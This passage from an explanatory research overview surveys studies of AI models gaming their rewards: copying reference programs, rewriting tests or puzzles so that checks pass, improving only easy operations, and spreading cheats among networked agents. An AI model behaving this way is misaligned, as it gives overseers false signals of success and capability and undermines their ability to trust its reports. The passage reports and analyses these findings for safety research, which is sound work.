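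Cheating also doesn't always cause reward error. An agent that copies the official fix for a bug has cheated, but the fix may well work, in which case the passing test result is accurate for the patch and misleading only as a measure of the agent's skill. Reward error can also occur without cheating, as when an honest agent writes a faulty patch that happens to pass.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) comes closer to measuring the error. The researchers ran 873 attempts from a set used to fine-tune a coding model and compared the patches with the official fixes. In 19.4% of the attempts, the patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the official fix in a case described in the bug report. Better tests are hard to produce automatically. When language models wrote tests to repair the flawed tasks, 61.9% of the new tests rejected the official fix.

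Cheating rates are still some evidence of whether training could find the behaviour. At a rate of 0.8%, a model would cheat about eight times in every thousand attempts, which is more than enough for reinforcement learning to find the behaviour if it were rewarded.

### Size and ease of reach

An exploit can matter because its reward is very large or because a policy can reach it easily. An ideal policy would favor even a rare exploit if the reward were large enough, but a policy trained by trial and error must first produce the exploit, or something close to it, before the size of the reward can affect training.

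The Q*bert bug was very large but hard to reach. At the other extreme, *Dr. Kernel* (2026) describes models that were supposed to write fast programs but copied the reference program instead. The copy is correct and runs at about the original speed, so the model easily earns a reward without improving the program.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on how the ease of reaching an exploit affects cheating, because the researchers varied that ease while keeping the rewards the same. Their models had to combine given numbers to make a target number, but could also rewrite the puzzle or the test. The proxy reward recorded whether the test passed, and a separate check recorded whether the answer was right. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, only two learned to cheat.

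They then took the models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2% were cheats that had passed the test. The models still cheated on almost no problems when reinforcement learning began, but several learned to cheat within 100 steps. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen model ended up cheating on 96.3% of problems, while a Llama model of similar size still hardly ever cheated.

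A cheat earned the same reward in both experiments, so the size of the reward cannot explain the difference. Fine-tuning could have changed the models in other ways, but another test suggests that the cheats in the examples were responsible. With the number of examples fixed at 2,000, three smaller models took longer to start cheating when 5% of the examples were cheats than when 10% or 20% were. This fits the earlier simple model of gradient training, in which an exploit takes over sooner if it starts out more common.

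How easily a model reaches an exploit also depends on how hard the honest solution is. *Kevin* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model, which often failed to write a correct program of its own, frequently copied the reference program. These copies were likely the only outputs that earned any reward, so training reinforced them strongly. The researchers switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model, but it still took shortcuts on harder tasks, improving only the simple operations and leaving the computationally intensive ones unchanged.

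Models can become more likely to use an exploit without any further training. In the text games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models often played several games before they found an exploit, but almost always used it again afterwards. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents also learn exploits from each other. The experiments used six leading models. In the first round, agents had been told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted and had no teammates' work to read, and 33% of them cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

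The effect persisted after an AI reviewer rejected a cheat, with 34% of agents still cheating. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These rates correspond to surprisals of 0.8 and 3.9 nats, using the same measure as for rare strings. Testing agents individually can therefore greatly underestimate how easily a group will reach an exploit.
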